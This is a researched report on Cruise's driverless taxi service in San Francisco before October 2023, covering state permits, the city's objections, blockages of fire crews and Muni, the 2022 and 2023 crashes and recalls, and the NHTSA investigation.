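# Cruise robotaxi incidents and San Francisco's opposition before October 2023

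## How Cruise's driverless service worked and who regulated it

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a taxi service in San Francisco using cars with no human driver, known as robotaxis. The state of California licensed the service. City officials complained that the cars stopped in traffic, delayed buses and got in the way of fire crews, and they asked the state to let the service grow only in steps. The state allowed a citywide expansion in August 2023, then suspended Cruise's permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The earlier record is therefore relevant to what the company and its regulators already knew.

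### From test drives to paid rides

Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. GM owned 80% of the company in June 2022, according to Route Fifty's *Driverless Taxis Hit the Streets* (2022). The San Francisco fleet consisted of electric Chevrolet Bolts with cameras, radar and laser sensors. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, did all the driving.

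Cruise needed permission from two state agencies before it could sell driverless rides. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger service in them. Each agency has a testing stage and a commercial stage, which it calls deployment.

The DMV gave Cruise a permit for driverless testing in October 2020, and that December the company began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In June 2021 Cruise received the first permit in the CPUC's driverless pilot program, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Pilot Program to Test Driverless Rides* (2021). A pilot permit allows a company to carry passengers but not to charge them. On 30 September 2021 the California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Cruise and its competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent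 company, Alphabet. Insurance Journal's *GM, Alphabet Win California's First Autonomous Permits for Passenger Rides* (2021) reported that Cruise's permit covered driverless rides at night in parts of San Francisco, while Waymo's still required a safety driver.

Cruise applied to the CPUC for the remaining permit on 5 November 2021. While it waited, it opened its free rides to the public, and on 28 February 2022 the CPUC (2022) let both companies charge fares as long as a safety driver was in the car. On 2 June 2022, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) gave Cruise the state's first approval for paid rides with no driver. Cruise could charge for driverless rides between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph, on selected streets outside the downtown core, but not in heavy rain or fog. The streets, hours, speeds and weather in which a car is approved to operate make up its operational design domain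 (ODD). Cruise proposed a fleet of up to 30 cars.

The limits were looser than they sound. The figure of 30 cars came from Cruise's own application, and the CPUC did not require a new filing to add more. The limits on hours and streets applied only to paid driverless rides. By August 2023, Cruise could also offer free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). In the SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), city officials complained that when a Cruise car blocked a street, they could not tell which permit it was running under. They added that Cruise was already serving part of the downtown core under the 2022 approval.

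### Who decided what

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and light rail and manages its streets, wrote most of the city's filings together with the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Neither agency could grant or refuse a robotaxi permit.

The DMV regulated technical safety. Applicants had to certify that their cars could detect and respond to road situations in compliance with state and local traffic law, and the DMV approved the conditions in which the cars could operate (the ODD). The public had no part in that process, and in 2022 the city could not find a public map of the approved area. The CPUC oversaw passenger service and required a Passenger Safety Plan explaining, among other things, how riders would find the right car, get in and out safely and reach a person at the company. Either agency could suspend its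 own permit, and a DMV suspension also automatically ended the CPUC's permission.

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handled vehicle defects and recalls. It also ruled on exemptions from federal vehicle standards. In February 2022, GM and Cruise asked for permission to deploy a limited number of cars with no steering wheel or brake pedal (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA did not decide where or when a robotaxi could pick up passengers.

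Cruise relied on this division of labour from the start. In its December 2021 reply to the city's first comments, Cruise (2021) argued that the CPUC should not consider whether Cruise's cars could recognise legal parking spaces, obey a traffic officer or respond to a siren, because those were technical matters for the DMV. It also argued that compliance with parking and traffic rules was a matter for the city's own officers. On Cruise's reading, the CPUC would consider few of the city's concerns, although it was the agency that took public comments.

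When the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) approved the expansion of Cruise's service in August 2023, it declined to cap the fleet or change the operating conditions that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved, saying the DMV had authority over the cars' technical ability. Los Angeles had asked for the power to require local permits for driverless cars, but the CPUC refused to delegate its authority over passenger service, though cities could enforce traffic law.

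### Ticketing a car with no driver

In late 2021, both Cruise and the city assumed that San Francisco could ticket a driverless car. Cruise told the CPUC that the city could "ticket and fine the Cruise AV" when an officer witnessed a violation. Then, on 1 April 2022, police stopped a Cruise car that was driving without headlights and had nobody inside to cite. City officials reread the statute and reversed their position, concluding that the city could not ticket a driverless car, in the SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC's Application* (2022), dated 19 May.

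Under their reading of section 40500 of the California Vehicle Code, an officer who stops someone for a moving violation, such as speeding, writes a notice to appear in court with the person's name and address. A driver without identification may have to give a thumbprint. The driver signs the notice, and the officer lets the driver go. Officers can't follow this procedure when the car is empty. They could still leave a parking ticket on a driverless car, and the authorities could mail its owner a red-light camera ticket or a "fix-it" ticket, but they had no way to issue a citation for most other moving violations.

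The city compared the penalties for human drivers and driverless cars. A human driver whom an officer caught running a red light in San Francisco faced a $490 penalty and a point on the licence. Speeding by up to 15 mph, impeding traffic or making an unsafe turn carried a $238 penalty and a point. A driverless car faced no penalty for any of these violations, and they had no effect on the company's permit. The gap also meant there would be no citation records to show how often driverless cars broke the rules.

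In its June 2022 resolution the CPUC called this a "perceived" gap and left the Vehicle Code to the DMV. It promised to collect reports of police encounters whether or not a citation followed, and it invited local authorities to send in incident reports. It added that it could suspend a permit if unsafe behaviour became evident, a far heavier penalty than a $238 ticket and therefore harder to use. By February 2023 Cruise had narrowed its own claim, telling the CPUC that local officials could cite its cars for *non-moving* violations. So in both years police could pull a driverless car over, ticket it for parking and report what they saw, but they could not ticket it for most driving errors.

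### What happens when the car cannot continue

A driverless car eventually meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as a lane closed off with cones or a truck blocking the only way forward. The car then stops by default. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition, on the reasoning that a stationary car is less likely to hurt someone than one that drives on without a reliable plan. The car contacts remote assistance staff, who advise it from a distance. It drives on if their advice resolves the problem. Otherwise, the company sends people to remove the car by hand. The city calls this a vehicle retrieval event in its filings.

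How long it took to clear a stopped car depended on how fast the remote staff answered and how far away the retrieval crew was. In November 2021 the city suggested that the CPUC ask Cruise whether its cars needed help from remote advisers to follow a traffic officer's directions, and what response times it set for those advisers. A year later, the SFMTA used 911 calls from between late May and December 2022 to estimate that unplanned stops lasted from minutes to hours.

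Remote assistance also needs a working data connection. Without one, staff cannot see what is in front of the car or send it advice, and the car may have to stay put until the connection returns or a crew arrives. Cars in the same neighbourhood rely on the same mobile network, and a whole fleet relies on the same company servers, so a single fault can cut off many cars at once. If they all stop, the retrieval crew has several cars to reach.

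The 911 callers reported clusters of several Cruise cars obstructing more than one lane and direction of travel in 15% of the unplanned stops known to the city from those seven months. The full set of reports included some Waymo cars, but the large majority concerned Cruise. The SFMTA did not identify a cause. A lost connection is one possible cause, but cars that run the same software may also all stop at the same obstacle, and a stalled car can become an obstacle for the next one.

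A stop that protects the car and its passengers can still endanger everyone around it, because other drivers may brake hard or swerve into another lane, a bicycle lane or a crosswalk. A human driver who ends up in the wrong place usually backs out, but in April 2022 a driverless Cruise car stayed where it was and blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. City officials concluded from that episode that stopping is not always the right way to reach a minimal risk condition. They later argued more generally that avoiding a crash by stopping does not prove that a car drives safely if its own behaviour created the risk.

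Collision statistics can miss this kind of harm. The city warned that if a cyclist merged into traffic to get around a stopped robotaxi and another vehicle hit the cyclist, the CPUC's rules would not require the robotaxi's operator to report the crash.

### What the city asked for

San Francisco first objected to stops that Cruise had planned. On 3 November 2021 the company posted two videos of driverless rides, which city staff reviewed for the SFMTA's *Comments on Cruise Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021). They counted 14 pick-ups and drop-offs, all in a travel lane, some with an available passenger-loading zone in view. Cruise said the two videos shared one ride, which would make 12 separate stops. The city argued that stopping in the lane makes passengers walk through traffic and is worst for people with disabilities, who need the curb. It conceded that many human drivers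 do the same, but they risk a ticket, and the city saw no reason to program driverless cars to repeat a common human fault.

Cruise replied that the stops were legal. California lets commercial vehicles stop more than 18 inches from the curb when "reasonably necessary" for loading, and Cruise said its cars looked for curb space first and double-parked only when they found none. None of the filmed stops was on a street where the city had banned double-parking. In the stop the city had criticised most closely, the passenger had asked for a pick-up on the opposite side of the street and was standing by the loading zone to film the car's arrival. The stop took under two minutes.

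By May 2022, city staff had reviewed 75 videos showing at least 85 Cruise pick-ups and drop-offs, and had found no passenger picked up at the curb, even where there was room. The videos were promotional clips and employees' posts, not a random sample of rides, but Cruise had little reason to leave its best stops out of what it published. The SFMTA concluded that Cruise had not engineered its cars to recognise and use legal curb space.

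The city's November comments also complained that Cruise's reports to the CPUC up to August 2021 showed only 17 passengers and 52.4 miles of passenger-service testing, apparently all with a safety driver, and no wheelchair-accessible trips. They further objected that the first service area held about a third of the city's population but only 19% of its Hispanic and 24% of its Black residents. The city asked CPUC staff to investigate whether the cars could make lawful stops, not to refuse approval. If staff then favoured approval, the city wanted Cruise limited to 30 cars, the initial area and the hours from 10 pm to 6 am, with a new application for any change.

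The tone in May 2022 was friendlier than the demands. City officials called Cruise's driving system a "fantastic technical achievement", welcomed the choice to start late at night, and wrote that the car generally seemed to drive cautiously, "with some conspicuous exceptions". But they warned that the draft approval would put no ceiling on the number of cars, and that what was tolerable with 30 cars at night would not be with hundreds by day. They asked for:

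- a new filing whenever Cruise enlarged its fleet or changed its vehicle model
- a public map of the approved area
- a regular working group of Cruise, the city and CPUC staff to review pick-ups and encounters with emergency crews
- a series of public workshops on data and disability access
- a way for riders to request a wheelchair-accessible vehicle in Cruise's app

The CPUC granted some of these requests. It agreed to post the approved area on its website and, over Cruise's objection, kept a rule that its staff must approve any change to hours, streets, speed or weather in advance. It said only that fleet growth might be significant enough to require a filing, and that Cruise had promised to discuss it. It left the working group for a future workshop and encouraged wheelchair access without requiring it.

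The CPUC agreed with the city that stopping in travel lanes creates risks for passengers and other road users, but it did not rule on whether such stops were legal. It had very little data for measuring the risk, because all the companies in its pilot programs together had driven fewer than 2 million miles in passenger service, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that. It approved the permit because the service's night hours, low speeds and small area limited exposure to the risk, and it ordered Cruise to report at a workshop on how its pick-ups were going. In January 2023, when Cruise was already asking to serve the whole city around the clock, the SFMTA was still urging the CPUC to hold the workshop.

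## The 2022 incidents, the June crash and the recall

In April 2022, while the CPUC was considering Cruise's application to charge for driverless rides, San Francisco police officers, firefighters and signal workers had awkward encounters with empty Cruise cars. City officials described all three in their May comments to the CPUC.

### Police, firefighters and a signal crew

On 1 April police officers saw a Cruise car driving along Clement Street with its headlights off and pulled it over. The car stopped, then drove across the intersection and stopped again. A bystander filmed it. Marioni (2022), in *Self-driving robotaxi caught on video speeding away from San Francisco police*, reported Cruise's reply that the car had acted as planned. The title overstates the incident, since the car crossed only one intersection. According to Cruise, human error had left the headlights off, the car had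 moved to a safer spot as intended, and police had issued no citation. The company also let city staff watch the car's footage, which the SFMTA called "extremely valuable". Cruise's explanation accounts for the second stop better than for the headlights, because the ADS had driven the car without them until police intervened.

The second encounter was more serious. At about 4 am on 5 April, a fire engine with its lights and siren on was heading to a three-alarm fire, one big enough to need extra crews. A garbage truck at work blocked its lane, so the crew had to use the oncoming lane to get past. A Cruise car coming the other way stopped in that lane beside the truck, blocking the street. The car could have made room by reversing, but it stayed where it was, and the fire engine could not pass until the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck.

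Templeton (2022), in *Cruise Robotaxi delays SFFD fire truck*, gave Cruise's side. The car had detected the fire engine, pulled to the right, stopped and called remote assistance, but parked cars kept it from pulling over far enough. An intersection was directly behind it, and Cruise generally programmed its cars not to reverse into one. Templeton put the delay at 25 seconds and thought the Fire Department was probably overstating the incident, because the garbage truck was the main obstruction and some human drivers would also be scared to back into an intersection.

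The delay was short because the garbage truck's driver was nearby. Cruise declined to say whether its car could have backed into the intersection, on its own or on instructions from remote staff, so nobody outside the company could tell how long the fire crew would have waited if the truck had not moved. The city told the CPUC that the fire caused property damage and injuries, but did not say the delay had made them worse.

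At about 1:35 am on 30 April, a Cruise car stopped at Third and 25th streets, where SFMTA employees were repairing light-rail signals behind a line of cones. It blocked the only open through lane for about five minutes. Cruise had a phone number for emergency workers, but the signal crew had no way to reach anyone at the company.

### The crash on 3 June

On 3 June, the day after the CPUC approved paid driverless rides, a Cruise car in driverless mode collided with another car while turning left. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) gives the company's account of the crash.

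The Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The ADS predicted that the other car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then made the Cruise car brake hard to avoid a severe front-end collision. The braking kept it out of the predicted path but left it stopped in the intersection. The other driver swerved out of the turn lane, continued straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear.

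Smart Cities Dive reported that the crash caused injuries, but Cruise did not mention any in its recall filings. The filings quoted the police report, in which officers named the speeding car as the "party at most fault".

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA a day later, under a standing federal order on crashes involving automated driving. It also stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where they drove. On 6 July it installed new software on all the affected cars, then gradually allowed the turns again.

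### A recall of software that Cruise had already replaced

On 26 August, seven weeks after the update, Cruise filed a recall covering 80 units of the ADS running a software version that it had released on 13 May. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. The manufacturer normally has to notify owners and offer a free repair. Cruise and GM owned every car, and the update had already fixed the defect, so the recall's practical effect was to put the failure and the fix on the public record.

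Cruise had not planned to file a recall notice. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise said that NHTSA had suggested one as the right way to inform the public, and that it had agreed "in deference to the agency's position". It described the filing as voluntary and the crash as a "singular, exceptional event". It said the car had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision.

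Cruise's entries on NHTSA's form are more critical of the software. Cruise had to describe the hard braking under the heading for the defect, and it reported that 100% of units had the defect. Under the heading for the safety risk, it acknowledged that a car with the old software might not correctly predict another driver's sudden change of path or react to it sufficiently. It also stated that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

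The police finding does not settle the matter either, because officers judged which party was most to blame under traffic law, while a recall concerns the product. A robotaxi will regularly meet people who speed or use the wrong lane, and its software has to handle them.

Cruise stressed that only one such incident had occurred in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That suggests the failure was rare, but one crash is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the true risk had been one in 50,000 turns, Cruise would still have had a 29% chance of seeing at most one crash in that many turns. Its driverless cars also worked mainly at night, when there is less oncoming traffic.

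### The Gough Street cluster and the employee letter

At around 10 pm on 28 June, days after the paid service began, Cruise cars began gathering near the corner of Gough and Fulton streets. At one point they blocked two of the three lanes on Gough, a major one-way road. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) put the number of cars at 13. A bouncer at a nearby bar counted more than 20, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022), while Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours* mentioned only "a small fleet".

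The bouncer said that the first Cruise employee arrived after about 20 minutes. Staff then had to move the cars by hand, and their own double-parked cars took up more of the road. They finished after midnight. At about 12:30 am, a Twitter user reported four more Cruise cars idling near Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, where other drivers were reversing off the block to get around them. Police told the Examiner that they had received no reports of either event, although the first had blocked a main road for two hours.

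Cruise apologised for an "issue" that had made some cars "cluster together" and said it had not affected any passengers. It later attributed the Gough Street stoppage to connectivity problems between the cars and their remote advisers. When NHTSA asked what the company had done to prevent a repeat, GM and Cruise described technical and operational fixes. In March 2023 they said no cluster "of a similar scale" had occurred since. City records for 2022 are consistent with that statement, but they include smaller groups, such as five cars on 3 December.

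In May 2022 someone who claimed to work for Cruise warned the CPUC about such clusters in an anonymous letter. The CPUC confirmed that the letter arrived nearly two weeks before it voted to approve the paid service, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. The writer said that Cruise cars were stalling "with regularity", alone or in clusters, often in lanes where they could block emergency vehicles. Remote staff could sometimes guide a stalled car to the side of the road, but in some cases the fallback systems also failed and the car blocked the lane until a tow truck came.

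The writer also called Cruise a "chaotic environment" and said an internal safety report had gone unprocessed for at least six months. The writer added that employees generally thought the service was not ready for the public but were afraid to admit it because of what managers and investors expected.

Smart Cities Dive noted that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, could not verify that the letter's writer worked for Cruise. The claims about morale and internal reports therefore rest on one unidentified person. The description of the stalls is more credible because the CPUC received the letter about a month before the Gough Street cluster.

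Cruise responded that several government agencies tracked and published its safety record, according to SlashGear's *This Alarming Anonymous Letter Put Cruise Robotaxis Under Investigation*. Agencies did collect crash reports, but the SFMTA pointed out in January 2023 that the CPUC received no data on stops that blocked traffic, which were the letter writer's main complaint. The CPUC said it was looking into the letter.

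### Buses and trains in September

In late September Cruise cars blocked San Francisco's public transit system, Muni, three times in nine days. The SFMTA worked out how long each blockage lasted and how many passengers were on the affected vehicles.

| Date in 2022 | Place | Obstruction | Delay | Passengers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September, 10:10 pm | O'Farrell Street at Franklin Street | a Cruise car in the bus lane | about 21 minutes | 19 |
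| 23 September, 9:07 pm | Mission Street near 29th Street | five Cruise cars across three lanes | at least 13 minutes | 45 |
| 30 September, late evening | Carl and Cole streets | a Cruise car across both light-rail tracks | about 7 minutes | 140 |

On Mission Street, two cars stood in the bus lane, two in the lane beside it and one across the double yellow line, facing oncoming traffic. Bus drivers can sometimes steer around a single stopped car, but these five left no gap. The blockage began almost an hour before Cruise was allowed to start paid driverless rides, so the limit on those hours could not have prevented it.

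At Carl and Cole streets, the Cruise car narrowly missed a light-rail train and then stopped on the tracks. The SFMTA knew of at least three more times in the following months when Cruise cars blocked trains, for 9 to 18 minutes each.

These delays were small for a big city, but the SFMTA's larger argument was about what such blockages would do during the day. It calculated that the Mission Street blockage could have affected roughly 6,000 riders at peak hours, the O'Farrell Street one 3,000 and the Carl and Cole one 2,700. Each figure is about a tenth of the daily ridership on the affected lines, so these are estimates of how many people might have some knock-on delay. The SFMTA projected far fewer passengers on the blocked vehicles themselves, about 100 on Mission Street and 180 at Carl and Cole during the day.

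However, one delay can cause others. The SFMTA cited a case study of the Market Street subway in which a 15-minute delay led to two and a half hours of residual congestion.

The agency asked Cruise to meet to discuss how to prevent further blockages. Cruise had held such meetings about police and fire incidents, but it declined to discuss the transit incidents in detail. On 27 September the CPUC said it was examining the previous week's stalls and working with the companies to learn how often, where and in what conditions they happened (The Washington Times, 2022).

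### The 92 reports

San Francisco's count, based on complaints, was the best available. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, the city received reports of 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in travel lanes. Most involved Cruise cars, but some involved Waymo's. December had the most reports of any month since the CPUC approved Cruise's paid service.

The SFMTA mapped the locations:

- 88% were on streets with Muni service
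- 70% were on the 12% of the city's streets that account for more than 68% of severe and fatal crashes
- 60% were on the bicycle network
- 19% were in intersections

The categories overlap, since a single street can have a bus line, a bicycle lane and a bad crash record. The percentages show that the reported stops happened in places where a blockage could do harm, but not that Cruise cars were more likely to stall there. Busy streets have more witnesses, and Cruise's cars may have driven on them more. The city would have needed to know how many miles the cars drove on each kind of street to separate these explanations, but Cruise had redacted even its total mileage in paid service from its public reports.

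For the same reason, nobody outside the company and its regulators could turn the 92 reports into a rate per mile or make a fair comparison with Waymo. The SFMTA acknowledged that Waymo might have drawn fewer complaints because it drove fewer driverless miles, because its cars performed better, or both. The true number of stops was almost certainly higher than 92, because most of the known ones happened late at night when few people were around to call. City staff asked the CPUC to require reporting of the location and duration of every unplanned stop, along with total driverless mileage.

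Three times in December, Cruise or OnStar, GM's in-car assistance service, called 911 about a passenger who was not responding to remote staff. Police and fire crews went out each time and found the passenger asleep.

### The city's comments and the federal investigation

San Francisco had already complained to NHTSA in September 2022, when the agency was considering GM's February request to exempt the Origin, its larger robotaxi without a steering wheel. CBS News' *San Francisco slams GM Cruise plan to add 5,000 robotaxis* reported that the company then had fewer than 100 cars in the city and wanted to add as many as 5,000 robotaxis nationwide.

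City officials listed 28 emergency calls about Cruise cars between 28 May and 5 September, plus 20 incidents they had found on social media. A third of the calls concerned several stalled cars at once, and the city reported two more "large group incidents" in August. Only 15% of the 92 reports up to December concerned several stalled cars. That fits Cruise's claim that it had made progress on preventing cars from stalling in groups, although total reports kept rising.

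Much of the city's argument concerned how long it took to clear a stopped car. In one August case, a dispatcher called Cruise four times in six minutes and nobody picked up. Staff could get into a stalled Bolt and drive it away, but the city understood that an Origin would need a tow truck. Cruise replied that its cars turned on their hazard lights when they could not proceed safely, and that staff restarted or collected them as quickly as possible. It declined to comment on the unanswered calls or the clusters.

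The city took no position on GM's request, but it wanted federal performance standards for robotaxis, which did not exist. The National Association of City Transportation Officials, which represents 91 city transit agencies, suggested that NHTSA refuse the exemption. Phoenix's mayor and the National Federation of the Blind wrote in favour of granting it.

On 12 December 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22-014) of Cruise's ADS, the first stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the opening document, covers an estimated 242 cars and two problems. The first was hard braking. In three crashes, another road user came up quickly from behind and hit a Cruise car that braked sharply. The crashes injured two people, and all three Cruise cars had a safety driver on board. The second problem was driverless cars becoming immobilised. NHTSA shared the city's concerns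 about swerving traffic and delayed emergency crews, and also worried about passengers stranded in unsafe places.

NHTSA did not know how many immobilisations there had been. It had learned of them from Cruise, the press and local authorities, and it cited the reports compiled by the SFMTA and SFCTA as evidence in its investigation.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 20 August 2024, after 20 months. It had analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). Four of those crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. In the total of 7,632, NHTSA counted every stop above certain thresholds, such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. On 9 August 2024, Cruise had recalled the software on its entire US fleet of 1,194 vehicles because the ADS could misjudge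 what close-following road users would do next, among other faults. Cruise again used software updates as the remedy.

NHTSA closed its inquiry into immobilised cars without a recall. It found that none of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, and that the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and how visible it was with its hazard lights on. That finding supports Cruise's view that stopping was usually a safe response. But NHTSA gave no figures in its closing summary for delays to emergency crews, although it had named them as a risk when it opened the case, and it never examined delays to Muni.

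## Fire Department complaints and street incidents in 2023

### Fire hoses

Shortly before midnight on 12 June 2022, a fire crew was pumping water through large hoses laid across Anza Street. An empty driverless car stopped at the hoses, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over them. The crew reported no damage or injuries. They did not name the company in their report (San Francisco Fire Department, 2023), but a senior officer who reviewed it called the incident "another Cruise mishap". The city later told the CPUC that the car belonged to Cruise.

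A car that drives over a charged (water-filled) hose can burst it and cut off the water to the fire. An empty hose can catch in a car's wheel and axle, and the moving car can pull it tight and sweep firefighters off their feet. Deputy Chief Darius Luttropp, who ran the Fire Department's operations, described both dangers in a declaration cited in the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023). California law forbids driving over a hose that a fire department is using.

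In January 2023 a Cruise car kept rolling towards a fire on the 1300 block of Hayes Street. A firefighter trying to keep it off the hoses shouted at it twice, banged on the hood and then smashed a window, and the car stopped. Mission Local (2023) published the firefighter's report, dated 22 January.

On 24 January, further along Hayes Street, a Cruise car drove between a fire engine and its crew and stopped on their hose. The crew reached remote staff through the car's intercom, but moving the car took another five minutes. On 9 May, a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose outside Fire Station 2 and damaged fittings used to connect several smaller hoses to a large one. A chief put the damage at several thousand dollars. The city said this happened during a drill, so no fire crew lost its water.

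### The March storm and the bus crash

On 21 March 2023 a windstorm brought down trees across San Francisco, and some pulled down Muni's overhead wires along Clay Street. Muni cut the power, but the wires still hung low over the road, so firefighters closed the block with caution tape and warning boards. Shortly before 10 pm two Cruise cars drove up the hill through the tape. A wire caught on their roof equipment, and they dragged it through a second line of tape until the tension stopped them at the next intersection. Two Cruise employees came and took manual control, and the cars had to go back half a block to free the wire.

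The officer who reported the incident noted that it would have been much more dangerous if the wire had still been live. The ADS failed to treat the tape as a road closure, avoid the wire, or stop the cars after they hit it. Fire crews filed reports on four incidents with driverless cars that day, the most for any day up to early August. The other three involved Waymo.

Two days later, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a Muni bus on Haight Street. According to The Robot Report, Cruise said the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. The company said nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023).

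The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise traced the crash to how its software predicted the movement of such vehicles. According to the company's explanation, quoted in InsideEVs (2023), the rear section had blocked the car's view of the front section. The software could then wrongly conclude that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, even while the bus was slowing down.

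Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and had updated the software on all the affected cars by 25 March. It then filed a recall covering 300 units of its automated driving system (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023). NHTSA (2023) dated the filing 4 April, ten days after the update. In 2022, Cruise had taken seven weeks to file a recall after fixing its software.

In a letter accompanying the recall, Cruise (2023) called the crash an "anomalous occurrence" and said the fault had caused no other collisions. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said a Cruise car should never rear-end a city bus, so even one such crash called for immediate action, according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023). The fault occurred only under narrow conditions, but articulated buses are common in San Francisco. The June 2022 crash had also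 begun with a wrong prediction of another vehicle's path.

Near misses left no such public record. On 24 July, a Cruise car merged so close to a Muni bus near Masonic Avenue and Turk Boulevard that the driver had to brake hard. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) pointed out in a 17 August letter to NHTSA that Cruise did not have to report the incident to any regulator.

### Station 36 and the mass shooting

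In the same letter, city officials wrote that three Cruise cars had blocked the way in and out of Fire Station 36 on 16 May. But the crew of Engine 36 reported that three Cruise cars had stopped near a fire engine outside 109 Oak Street, where a crash had left one of three lanes open. The cars brought slow traffic to a standstill, and other drivers honked at them. The crew did not mention a blocked station door or a delayed emergency call.

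On 4 May, a driverless car blocked Engine 36 from leaving its station for a building alarm. A battalion chief cancelled the call a few minutes later, and the car drove off only after the engine had backed inside. The crew did not name the company operating the car. The city may have combined this event with the one on 16 May, so the claim about 16 May is weak evidence against Cruise.

The clearest cases of robotaxis blocking a fire station involved Waymo. Its cars blocked Engine 2 on 5 June and 7 June, both times during medical calls. The first blockage took more than two minutes to clear and the second more than eight.

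A video from a mass shooting in the Mission District on 9 June caused a louder dispute. The shooting wounded nine people, and a robotaxi stopped in a lane in front of emergency crews. In the video, an unidentified person shouts, "You're blocking emergency, medical, and fire!" The car does not appear to move. SFist (2023) described the claim of interference as still unproven and reported that Cruise insisted its car had behaved properly.

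The Fire Department acknowledged that another lane was open but said the blockage could have been "catastrophic" on a narrower street, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times article from June 2023. The department's file contains no written report on the shooting, and the published accounts do not identify any crew or patient that the car delayed.

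### What firefighters reported

The written reports describe several kinds of interference:

- cars stopping in front of fire engines on their way to a call
- cars blocking station doors
- cars driving into emergency scenes or over hoses
- cars coming close to firefighters or their equipment
- cars parking where crews needed to work

One of the most serious cases was at about 3:50 am on 14 July, when Truck 5, which carries a long aerial ladder, arrived at an occupied apartment building on Post Street with flames coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car was stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the crew could have raised the ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street and began work without the ladder. The Cruise car drove on once the truck had moved. The crew did not report that anyone was hurt as a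 result.

On 12 June a Cruise car contributed to a minor crash involving a fire engine. Engine 18 was reversing along Lincoln Way, with two firefighters guiding the driver and an officer holding back traffic. Human drivers stopped for the officer, but the Cruise car kept coming. One of the firefighters looked away to watch the Cruise car and the officer, who was moving out of its path, and the engine backed into a parked car. The crash would not have appeared in Cruise's crash statistics, because the Cruise car hit nothing.

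City officials cited two cases from late July as evidence of slow communication, but the crews' own reports complicate both. On 26 July, a Cruise car stopped beside an engine at a fire on Balboa Street, where a firefighter was handling large hoses, and stayed for about 30 minutes. The officials wrote in their letter that someone eventually directed the car away remotely. The crew wrote only that it drove off, and marked on the form that nobody had contacted Cruise.

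On 28 July a Cruise car pulled up to Truck 5 outside its station, and clearing it took 17 minutes. A Cruise employee offered to have the car moved remotely if the crew took a traffic cone off its hood. The crew's officer refused until someone from the company arrived, because he did not trust the car near his crew. Part of the delay was therefore his choice, although earlier encounters gave him some reason for caution. In April another officer had written that he had seen these cars lurch unexpectedly.

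Construction crews had similar trouble. On 17 May a Cruise car entered a work zone near Ocean Avenue and stopped only when a worker directing traffic stepped in front of it. It then circled the block and came back twice.

### Reconciling the counts

The published totals for 2023 differ mainly because they cover different periods and companies. The Los Angeles Times counted at least 39 Fire Department reports between 1 January and June. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), the city's slides for a state hearing on 7 August, gives a 2023 total of about 50. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson gave a total of 55 at the hearing, and Mission Local (2023) reported the same number the next day. All these figures include both Cruise and Waymo.

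The department's file accounts for most of the difference. With duplicates removed, it contains 54 incidents up to 6 August: 35 involving Cruise cars, 18 involving Waymo cars and one involving an unidentified company. Adding the broken-window case from January, which is missing from the file, brings the total to 55. Three of the 55 date from 2022, leaving 52 for 2023, close to the figure on the slides.

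In its August letter, the city counted "more than 43" reports on Cruise alone by 16 August. The file also supports that figure, because it lists eight more Cruise incidents between 10 and 16 August.

| Reports | Period | Companies | What they cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 39 | 1 January to June 2023 | Cruise and Waymo | Fire Department | Firehouse |
| about 50 | 2023, up to the hearing | Cruise and Waymo | Fire Department | Nicholson and colleagues |
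| 55 | up to 8 August 2023 | Cruise and Waymo | Fire Department | Mission Local |
| more than 43 | April 2022 to 16 August 2023 | Cruise | Fire Department | City and County of San Francisco |
| almost 600 | June 2022 to June 2023 | Cruise and Waymo | all street interference | City and County of San Francisco |
| 431 | up to 16 August 2023 | Cruise | all street interference | City and County of San Francisco |

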